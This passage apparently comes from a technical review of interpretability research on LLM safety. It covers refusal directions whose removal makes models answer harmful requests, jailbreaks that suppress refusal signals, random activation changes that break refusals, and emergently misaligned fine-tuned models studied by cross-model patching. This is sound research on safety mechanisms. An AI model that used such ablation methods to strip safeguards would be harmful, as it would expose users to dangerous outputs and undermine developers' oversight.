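| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
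| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Without a system prompt, removing one direction makes most answers harmful in all six models. With the default system prompt, which tells Llama-2 to avoid harmful content, the Llama-2 models still give few harmful answers after the removal, so something other than this direction can evidently keep them from complying. The wording of the system prompt does not fully explain this, because the same text made little difference to the Qwen models.

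Removing the refusal direction lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, where every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. That benchmark includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

### Control is not location

These results show that changing one direction can control refusal. They don't show that refusal is located there, although readers often conclude that it is. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token position, which erases whatever any head or MLP block contributes along it, so the experiment can't show which components made those contributions. The refusal direction could be like component C in the OR circuit, which only passes on what other components supply.

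*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal in OLMo, an open model, even though dozens of attention heads write that direction and none produces it alone. Removing any single direction is not enough in GPT-OSS, where refusal is spread across the reasoning the model writes before answering.

Arditi and colleagues are more cautious than many who cite them, describing their work mainly as an existence proof. They say the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Gemma's answer about yoga fits that possibility, since the stated reason was harm.

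### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the request. They were most interested in the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused.

When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for other requests it answered. When it refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the request and those for other refused requests at the end of the prompt. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful,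 and those at the end of the prompt whether the model will refuse.

A difference of means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a question for which a harmful request calls for agreement. They asked whether a user's request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their examples include these:

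| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| make a cake | none | No |
| make a cake | add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| make a cake | add the refusal direction | No |
| make a bomb | none | Certainly |
| make a bomb | reverse the harmfulness direction | No |
| make a bomb | add the refusal direction | No |

The last row is the most informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have left the answer at "Certainly". Instead, the answer changed to "No", which suggests that the direction promotes refusing words regardless of how the model judges the request. The third row is weaker evidence because "No" is both the correct answer and a refusing word there.

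Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, much as Chowdhury and colleagues found for roleplay prompts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), Llorente-Saguer also detected harmful intent from the activations of 12 models, including versions with refusal removed. But in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that ended the instruction explained the values along the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs, so a direction measured at that position may partly track how requests end. The "Certainly" test is better evidence than the clusters because changing the activations changed the model's answer.

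### More than one direction

A model may also refuse because it lacks an ability, because a question is incomplete, or because it misclassifies a harmless request as harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 categories in three models. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, so they overlapped but were far from identical.

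Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma-2-9B raised refusals to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions mainly changed the wording of the refusals, but other differences are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything. Removing the directions gave different results. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the model stopped refusing after removal.

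| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| one category's direction (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| direction from a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Adding almost any of the directions can therefore cause refusal, but removing just one usually fails to prevent it. Either redundancy or simple geometry could explain this. Suppose that only one direction, u, matters, and that the experimenter has found a direction v whose cosine similarity with u is c. Removing v leaves 1 − c² of the signal along u, which is 75% if c is 0.5. Adding v still pushes the activation along u, and adding twice as much can make up for the poor match. The mixture may work better because averaging over many kinds of refusal cancels what is specific to each.

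The single-category figures also need caution. The paper's table gives 1.8–14.1% for the safety direction, which is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere that removing this direction makes refusals collapse on safety prompts.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation instead of averaging to search for vectors that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed, with little effect on harmless prompts. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such vectors with up to five dimensions. A cone here contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors using no negative weights.

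A single important direction, u, could not easily explain a five-dimensional cone. The squared cosines between u and five perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at least one of the five has a squared cosine of 0.2 or less, and removing that direction leaves at least 80% of the signal along u. The evidence is weaker for the highest-dimensional cones because more of their vectors worked poorly.

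Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular direction weakened in later layers, as would happen if the first helped produce the second. They therefore searched for "representationally independent" directions, meaning that removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several, and removing each one produced more harmful answers than intervening with a random vector.

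In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these independent directions together produced steadily more harmful answers. Removing four had a larger effect than removing the difference-of-means direction. The gradual rise suggests that the directions' contributions add up, because if the directions were perfectly redundant, refusal would have survived until the last one was removed.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a search rewarded for changing the output can also find a pathway the model does not normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by optimising text to suppress one of the independent directions. The text led the model to give harmful answers 36% of the time, so prompts can affect the model's activity along this direction. But the optimisation also rewarded compliance directly, so the result doesn't show that suppressing the direction caused those answers.

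In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) separated Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests from its refusals to reveal the system prompt or other details about itself. They found a cosine similarity of 0.25 between the directions for the two kinds of refusal, then ablated the 250 SAE features most associated with each kind.

| Features ablated | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
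|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| those for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| those for questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

This is a double dissociation, and it has the limits described for lesion studies. The result comes from only 10 to 20 test prompts per category. The fall to 35% is also partly a change of wording. A model used to judge the same answers classified most of the lost refusals as evasions, and only 10% of all answers as neither refusals nor evasions.

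Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction while Gemma answered questions about itself. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13–2.16. A direction can therefore affect the wording of a model's refusals without determining whether it refuses.

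### Dormant refusal features

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, broke refusal down into SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they first collected features that point in nearly the same direction as the refusal direction. They then discarded those whose ablation hardly changed the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. Finally, they used a statistical model of feature pairs to find other features that interact with the ones they had kept.

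After the second stage, ablating the remaining features led Llama to comply with about 70% of the prompts and Gemma with about 33%. But 77 of Llama's features and 1,656 of Gemma's were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Prakash and colleagues stopped ablating these inactive features, expecting no change, but compliance fell from about 600 prompts to 372 in Llama and from about 285 to 103 in Gemma.

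Setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already zero, so the inactive features must have become active once the others were ablated. The dormant backups discussed earlier behave the same way.

It is less certain that these features are a reserve mechanism for refusal. Ablating many features at once puts the model in an unusual state, which could itself cause other features to become active. Many of the selected features also had descriptions related to programming or punctuation. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features and checking whether the same dormant ones become active would help distinguish the two explanations.

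### Random directions also break refusals

Disturbing a model's activations can make it comply with harmful requests even when the disturbance is unrelated to refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added random vectors to the residual stream of models that had refused all 100 harmful requests in a benchmark. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. The average over 1,000 random directions and all the requests was 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

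The additions were large, at half to three quarters of the activations' average length, but they did not simply make the models incoherent. The judge counted nonsense as safe, and Llama lost less than 1% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. Adding SAE features with harmless meanings weakened refusal about as much. Of 1,000 such features, 817 made the model comply with at least one request it would otherwise refuse, and features that did so had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction.

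An investigator who tried 1,000 random directions on one refused request in Llama would find, on average, 46 that made the model comply. Each would look like a cause if reported alone. Patching has the same problem, because replacing an activation also shifts it, and part of the effect may come from the size of the shift rather than the information in the new activation. Investigators therefore need to compare a patch with random changes of the same size, at the same layer and token positions, on the same prompts. The layer matters because random vectors had much less effect late in the model. If the patch breaks 10% of refusals and the random changes break 5%, only the 5-percentage-point difference is evidence about the component.

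Removing a random direction usually changes an activation very little. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position, so an activation typically extends along a random direction by only about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, of its length. This makes a random direction too weak a control for a refusal direction along which the activation extends much further. A fairer control would move the activation as far as removing the refusal direction does. Another would remove the difference of means between two harmless topics, since the model represents those differences naturally.

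Random disturbance can't explain the largest effects of the refusal direction, such as the rise from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B. Random changes also seem less likely to cause refusal than to remove it. In Khindkar and Povarova's study, activating features for harmful requests made Gemma refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, while activating random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. A random baseline is most important for claims about a few heads or features whose effects are only several percentage points.

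### A bottleneck or a redundant set

A single direction still describes many refusals well. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this by controlling Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with one, two, three or five directions at once. They reasoned that if a behaviour needs several dimensions, control should improve as directions are added, then level off once there are enough. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction gave nearly the full effect in both models.

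They also report that different methods of extracting a direction work about equally well. This is weaker evidence for distinct directions than it seems, because one method was the ordinary difference of means and another usually gives nearly the same vector when that difference is large. Only the third method subtracts the average difference first, and it worked in Qwen but not in Llama.

The account failed when the models were instructed to refuse every request. Removing the safety directions did little to stop these refusals, and even five directions estimated for general refusal did not reliably control them. Wang, Miehling and colleagues estimated the general directions from written responses rather than requests, so a poor estimate could explain why those directions failed. But the small effect of removing the safety directions shows that a model can refuse without relying on the direction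 that controls its safety refusals.

The number of directions involved in refusal may depend on training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) presents evidence that training on refusals with similar opening words produces a nearly one-dimensional representation of refusal, while more varied openings can spread it over more directions and make removing a single direction less effective.

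If refusal has a bottleneck, every route to it passes through one direction. If it has a redundant set, several directions can each produce it. These experiments would give different results in the two cases:

| Experiment on a refused prompt | Bottleneck | Redundant set |
|---|---|---|
| remove one direction | refusal stops | refusal continues |
| measure the other directions' effects after that removal | no increase | their effects grow |
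| hold one direction at its harmless value while restoring other harmful activations | refusal does not return | refusal returns |

The first experiment supports a bottleneck for ordinary safety refusals, but not for Llama-2 with its system prompt or for refusals that an instruction requires. In the second, the dormant features are some evidence of growth, though at the level of features. The third is the most direct test because it blocks the proposed bottleneck and leaves any alternative route free to act. It needs the random controls described above because holding a direction fixed can itself disturb the model.

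Both descriptions can be true of the same model at different levels. In OLMo, many heads write to a direction, and removing that direction suppresses refusal. The direction is a bottleneck, but some of the heads that write to it may be able to replace one another. If so, an investigator could control refusal through the direction and still find no single head whose loss explains why the model answered a harmful request.

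## Experiments that patch between an aligned and a misaligned model

Removing a refusal direction shows how to control a finished model, but not what training changed inside it. If a well-behaved model starts giving harmful advice after a developer fine-tunes it, the change in its weights must be the cause, so the obvious comparison is between the model before and after fine-tuning.

### The same text in two models

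In cross-model patching, the experimenter gives both models the same text and copies some of one model's stored activations into the other. Because the text is identical, any difference between their activations comes from the weights. This avoids the differences in topic and wording that complicate harmful–harmless prompt pairs. Gautam and colleagues used this design in their sycophancy experiment, copying an activation from a trained model into the original.

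Copying from the original model into the misaligned one is noising if the behaviour under study is misalignment, and denoising if it is safety.

The two models would soon write different answers if each generated its own text, so the experimenter has to keep their texts matched. One way is to give both models an answer written in advance and measure the probability each assigns to it. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the other way, called dynamic activation patching. Before each new token, the experimenter runs the source model on all the text so far and copies the chosen activations into the receiving model, which then writes the next token.

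Patching between two models requires their components to correspond. Head 4 of layer 21 in one model has no particular relation to the same head in a model trained separately from scratch, so in practice the pair is a model and its fine-tuned copy, or two fine-tuned copies of the same model.

Even with a suitable pair, a patch mixes two kinds of change. Let f be a head with its original weights and f' the same head after fine-tuning, and let x and x' be the inputs that the head receives in the two models. The difference that the patch copies is

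f'(x') − f(x) = [f'(x) − f(x)] + [f'(x') − f'(x)]

The first bracket is the effect of the head's own new weights. The second is the effect of changes in earlier layers, which alter the head's input. A head whose weights never changed could therefore have a large patching effect. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could feed the original input x to the fine-tuned head and patch in only its output, f'(x).

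Cross-model patching also can't show which aspect of the training mattered. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice learns both to give bad advice and to write about medicine in the style and length of its training examples. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on good medical advice in the same format, would help separate these effects, as a well-chosen contrast prompt does within one model.

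### Three models with emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in models trained to write insecure code. Turner and colleagues then produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports advice.

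Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on each of those datasets. They trained small matrices added to the attention and MLP weights and kept the original weights frozen. A language model scored each answer, which counted as misaligned if it got below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. On 168 prompts outside the training topics, the medical, finance and sports models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

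To find the responsible heads, they needed a score for behaviour that unfolds over a whole answer. They took 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and averaged the residual stream over each answer's tokens. They then subtracted the aligned averages from the misaligned ones and used the mean difference as a direction for each fine-tuned model at each layer. Next, they copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, at every prompt token, and measured the change in cosine similarity between the original's state at the last prompt token and that direction. They measured this at layer 23, where the fine-tuned and original models differed consistently.

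When the 368 heads before layer 23 were ranked this way, three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random from the 80 heads in layers 18–22, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.02, so chance is a poor explanation. A better explanation is that all three models started from the same weights and were trained with the same random seed, and that Haseeb and Tahir estimated all three directions from the same answers, which the medical model had written.

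The five heads account for only part of the shift towards the direction. On ten validation prompts, patching all five into the original model closed about 22% of the gap at layer 23 for the medical model, 48% for finance and 52% for sports.

In the behavioural test, Haseeb and Tahir let each fine-tuned model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its five heads with the original model's outputs at every token. For comparison, they also replaced ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. This test is a useful check on the ranking because it reverses the direction of patching and uses complete answers instead of cosine similarity.

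| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Share of misaligned answers that remained | 59% | 25% | 27% |

The selected heads did better than every random set. They beat the random average by 42.8 percentage points in the finance model and 31.5 in the sports model. In the medical model the difference was 10.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2, so the true effect there could be very small. The number of coherent answers rose in all three models, so incoherence does not explain the improvement.

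The rate for each condition comes from 144 answers, 16 to each of nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir correctly resampled prompts rather than answers to calculate their intervals, but nine prompts can't represent the range of things people ask a model.

Most of the medical model's misalignment remained after it lost its five highest-ranked heads. The remaining misalignment could come from lower-ranked heads, from MLP blocks, which the fine-tuning also changed, or from layer 23 onwards, which the search did not cover. Self-repair could also hide part of the heads' contribution. Haseeb and Tahir therefore say that their experiment does not establish that the set of heads is complete or minimal.

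### Exchanging heads between misaligned models

Two models can use the same heads for different purposes. To test for this, Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another while both read the same prepared answers. They measured how much more probable the receiving model found the misaligned answer than the aligned one, using the average log-probability per token:

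share recovered = (score with donor's heads − score with original model's heads) / (score with own heads − score with original model's heads)

The finance model scored an average of 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads, and −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The medical heads therefore recovered 0.070 of the 0.120 difference, or 58%. The published figure is 59% because it averages the ratio over prompts. In the sports model, the medical heads recovered 83%. The other four exchanges recovered between 98% and 119%, so the finance and sports heads are almost fully interchangeable.

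On one of the nine prompts, however, the three heads made the misaligned answer less probable in all three models. The exchange still counted as successful because the donor's heads changed the probability in the same direction as the receiving model's own heads. The heads thus have similar effects in the three models, but those effects do not always favour misalignment, so the experiment does not support calling them "misalignment heads".

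Replacing the medical model's five heads in a copy fine-tuned on good medical advice barely changed its preferences, from −0.151 to −0.147. The intervention therefore does not make every medical fine-tune prefer aligned answers. Ranking the good-advice model's heads as well would be more informative, because it would show whether harmless fine-tuning also changes the three shared heads.

### Misalignment that came back

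Replacing a component in a trained model tests whether that model depends on it. Blocking the component during training is a harder test, because the model can learn another way to produce the behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by blocking the features that seemed to cause it.

They first compared the original model with a copy fine-tuned to give bad financial advice, and looked for SAE features at layer 20 whose activity had changed. They kept features that could both induce misalignment when they steered the original model and reduce it when they steered the misaligned one in the opposite direction. This gave 20 features. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty. For a feature whose activity rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

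max(0, activity in the new model − activity in the original)²

For a feature that becomes less active with misalignment, the two terms swap places. The model can still change these features freely in the harmless direction.

After one pass of ordinary fine-tuning over the data, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of the test prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and one 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when models were trained on other kinds of bad advice. Across six training topics, a penalty between these two strengths cut misalignment by 93% on average, while the models still learned most of the narrow task.

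Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the number of features they blocked mattered more than any single feature. Misalignment fell sharply once they blocked about 13. To test whether the three features added between the 10th and the 13th caused the drop, they blocked only those three, and the effect was weak. Testing features one at a time would therefore have revealed little about the effect of blocking the whole set.

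When training continued, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. One model that had gone through the data twice gave misaligned answers 32% of the time. Its penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so it was producing the behaviour by some means other than reactivating the blocked features in the forbidden direction.

Unlike self-repair, this recovery required new weights, so it is closer to the recovery of the birds that lost Nif. The experiment also kept rewarding bad financial advice, which favored rebuilding whatever produced it.

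Ustaomeroglu and Qu used cross-model patching to locate the new route. As the misaligned model wrote its answer, they replaced its layer-20 state at every token with the original model's. Misaligned answers fell from 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The layers after 20 kept their new weights, so they can't produce the misalignment without the altered state from layer 20. A training experiment supports this, since misalignment also returned when the researchers froze all the layers after 20.

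Because the patch replaced the entire residual stream, it narrows the search only to the first 20 layers.

In the other experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the states of the prompt's tokens at one layer and then let the model write its answer without further patching. Replacing states before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or later. Part of this difference may come from the design, because the answer's tokens attend to the prompt at every layer, and an earlier patch changes the prompt's states at more of those layers. They treat this result as weak evidence.

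They then repeated the feature search on the misaligned model and found 20 new features at layer 20. On average, these were about 60% as effective as the original features at inducing and reducing misalignment. Blocking a set of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower during long training. The first search had evidently found only some of the features at this layer that could control the behaviour.

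### Attribution within a single misaligned model

Even when the two models being compared are an ideal pair, the features that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones that cause the bad answers, and a model that learns many things at once changes many unrelated features. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI developed an alternative that ranks features using only the misaligned model.

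They sampled several answers to the same prompt and paired a misaligned one with an aligned one. For each answer, they estimated how much less probable it would become if a feature took its average value. This is mean ablation, and they approximated it from gradients, as attribution patching does. For feature direction d at one token of the prompt,

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over a wide range of prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is higher when the answer is less probable.

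For example, suppose the activation extends 2 units further along d than average. If the gradient along d is −0.2 for the misaligned answer, the attribution is −(−0.2) × 2 = 0.4, so averaging out the feature would raise that answer's loss by about 0.4. If the gradient is 0.1 for the aligned answer, the attribution is −0.2. The difference, 0.6, measures how strongly the feature favours the misaligned answer over the aligned one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over tokens and pairs of answers and kept the 100 features with the highest averages.

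The formula counts a feature only if its direction is unusually active and the answer's probability depends on it. This helps when investigating an actual failure, because a large gradient alone would also identify features that could produce the answer if someone turned them up, even if they were inactive at the time.

However, the method uses only the prompt's tokens, which limits what it can find. Activations at those tokens don't depend on what the model writes afterwards, so they are the same for both answers, and only the gradients differ. A feature that becomes active only while the model writes its answer can't score highly. The ranking shows which features made the misaligned answer more likely, but it can't explain why the model wrote that answer on one occasion and the aligned one on another, since that depended on random sampling.

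Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested two kinds of failure. They took 35 pairs of answers from a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from another model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

To check the rankings, the researchers steered with each feature separately, suppressing it in the misaligned model and amplifying it in an aligned one. Another model graded the new answers. In both tests, the top 100 features ranked by attribution included more that changed behaviour than the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. The average change was also larger. This is good evidence that attribution is better than comparing activity for finding features that can control the behaviour.

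The same feature came first in both rankings. Amplifying it also had the strongest effect of any feature tested, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The tokens most associated with it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature.

The feature's effect under steering is easy to overinterpret. Amplifying it produced aggressive answers with violent or extreme rhetoric, which a grader would naturally mark as misaligned, but the inaccurate health advice that started the problem may have sounded calm. The feature's high attribution suggests that it also contributed to the model's own misaligned answers, but doesn't show how much of the misalignment would remain without it.

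Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that their scores, like those from attribution patching, are unreliable where the response levels off. They also measured each feature by how far the activation extends along the feature's direction, ignoring the part of the autoencoder that decides whether the feature is active. Another feature with an overlapping direction could therefore get some of the credit.

### Does safety training act in one layer?

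The same comparisons can show how safety training improves a model. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of answers, each with one answer that people had preferred and one they had rejected. Patching one layer at a time from the tuned model into the base model raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, and Chaudhury concludes that alignment passes through a bottleneck around layer 8.

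The reverse patch weakens that conclusion. Copying the base model's activations into the tuned model changed very little. Chaudhury takes this to mean that alignment information flows in one direction, but an OR circuit would produce the same result. The middle layers are enough to shift the base model's preference, yet the tuned model keeps its preference when their activations are replaced, so something else in the tuned model must also support it.

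Chaudhury also used a regression to predict the size of the patching effect from how much the two models' activations differed at each layer. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, −0.18. The effect was therefore smaller on pairs where the models differed more at layer 8, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this difference carries the alignment.

Another experiment compared patching in activations from the tuned model's reading of the preferred answer with patching in those from its reading of the rejected one. Activations from the preferred answer raised its relative probability, and those from the rejected answer lowered it. Chaudhury interprets this as a directed reward signal. But the activations also contain information about the words of the answer they were recorded on, so patching them in could favour those words whether or not people preferred them.

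Chaudhury acknowledges that the results cover one pair of models and part of one dataset. The pair is also a poor test of preference training in particular, since instruction tuning teaches a model to hold a conversation and follow requests as well.

### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues looked for individual neurons instead of layers, in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary conversations, then trained it further for safety with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They ran the versions from before and after safety training on the same text and ranked the MLP neurons by how much their activations differed. They then patched the activations of the top neurons from the safety-trained version into the earlier one while it generated its answers.

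The 2025 version of the study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, reports that about 5% of neurons restore over 90% of the safety performance. The first version gives scores for each model with 20,000 neurons patched, or 2.9% to 5.7% of the total. A separate model scored the answers, and lower scores mean safer answers.

| Model | Before safety training | 20,000 neurons patched | After safety training | Share of the gap closed |
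|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

The last column gives the same normalised effect used for other patches. For Gemma, the patched score is 93% of the final score but closes only 81% of the gap between the score before safety training and the final score. The 93% figure is misleading because Gemma already had 60% of the final score before any safety training.

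Patching a random set of 20,000 neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. This rules out the possibility that any 20,000 neurons would work, but the control doesn't match the size of the activation changes, because the researchers selected the safety neurons for having the largest changes.

The training method also made a neuron-level explanation more likely. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained the model with a method that only rescales activations, and applied it only to the MLP layers. This keeps each neuron's meaning the same in both models, which makes patching easier to interpret. But the attention heads' behaviour could change only in response to changes in the MLP layers, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary safety training, which usually adjusts attention weights too, would rely on the same neurons. The researchers list this as a limitation.

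In a further experiment, the team trained one copy of each model for safety and another for helpfulness, and found about 15,000 neurons important to both. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpful model into the safe one made all three models more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction made them safer and less helpful. The neurons can therefore support either behaviour, depending on how active they are, so the name "safety neurons" describes how the researchers found them more accurately than what they do.

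### Toxicity: a few neurons or half the network

Another comparison of models before and after DPO shows that a plausible localisation can be incomplete. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium and Llama-2-7B produce less toxic text. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and found the 128 MLP neurons whose outputs pointed most strongly in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted insults or obscenities.

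DPO barely changed the models' weights. The toxic neurons were still there, but in GPT-2 they became less active. Lee and colleagues proposed that many small weight changes across the layers together shift the residual stream away from the states that activate these few neurons, and that this reduces toxicity.

As evidence for the neurons' role, the researchers subtracted one neuron's output vector from GPT-2's last layer. This lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, about 60% of the reduction from DPO, which lowered it to 0.208. But the researchers chose how much of the vector to subtract, so the result measures how well the vector can control toxicity, not how much DPO relies on the neuron.

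Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used cross-model patching to test directly whether DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons. If it does, giving those neurons their post-DPO activations in the original model should reproduce most of DPO's effect. In four models, they set each of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to its average activation after DPO. The percentages are shares of the reduction in toxicity that DPO achieved.

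| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four large groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 (23.9%) | 0.139 (121%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 (3.1%) | 0.278 (85%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.260 (94%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 (16.5%) | 0.138 (117%) |

The toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of the effect in every model. This share depends on the method, and earlier versions of the study reported different figures. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* put it at 31.8% after ablating the neurons, and *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* put it at 4.9% by measuring how far the neurons changed the activation along the probe's direction. In every version, most of the reduction comes from outside the toxic neurons.

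The four groups in the last column contain every neuron that wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO. They differ in whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity, and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. For example, a neuron whose vector points away from toxicity adds slightly to toxicity when its activation is −0.10, and a rise to −0.05 halves that contribution.

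Together, the neurons in these groups make up 52–58% of all the MLP neurons in each model (239,460 in Llama). The mechanism is therefore distributed, like the earlier example of 200 small contributions, but on a much larger scale. Patching the groups sometimes reduces toxicity more than DPO does because it leaves the other neurons unpatched, and many of those wrote more in the toxic direction after training. When Yang and colleagues patched the neurons that had become more toxic, toxicity rose, so general damage from replacing activations with averages can't alone explain the reductions.

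The order of patching affects how much of the drop in toxicity each group seems to cause. In Llama, the four groups are almost equal in size, and their output in the toxic direction fell by similar amounts. Yet patching the first group lowered toxicity by only 0.008, while adding the others one at a time lowered it by a further 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113. The last group seems to account for about half the reduction and the first for 4%. Averaging over different orders, as the Shapley value does, would divide the credit more fairly.

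Yang and colleagues then reproduced the reduction without using any activations from the DPO model. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction expected to reduce toxicity. Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same score as after DPO, although its text matched ordinary Wikipedia sentences somewhat less well. Tiny coordinated changes across many neurons are therefore enough to match DPO's toxicity score, although changing only a small set of neurons is not.

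These results don't contradict those of Chen, Wang and colleagues, who selected 20,000 neurons, about 80 times as many as Yang and colleagues' 256. They also chose neurons by how much training had changed them, not by their association with toxic words. Few of the top safety neurons in Llama-2 were recognisably connected with safety. Some promoted words about food, and others promoted closing brackets. Searching for neurons with a relevant meaning may therefore miss most of those that training uses.

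Yang and colleagues suggest that when changes are spread this thinly, a small disturbance almost anywhere in the model could release its harmful abilities. Korznikov and colleagues' finding that random vectors can break refusals fits this idea. However, refusing a request and avoiding toxic language are different behaviours, and the random vectors were much larger than the shifts that DPO produces.

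## Follow-up checks: does the located site replicate, and does changing it help

If an identified set of components causes a behaviour, a second search with different prompts should find roughly the same set. Changing that set should also alter the behaviour more effectively than changing other parts of the model. Researchers have tested both predictions, and neither holds reliably.

### Safety regions from ten datasets

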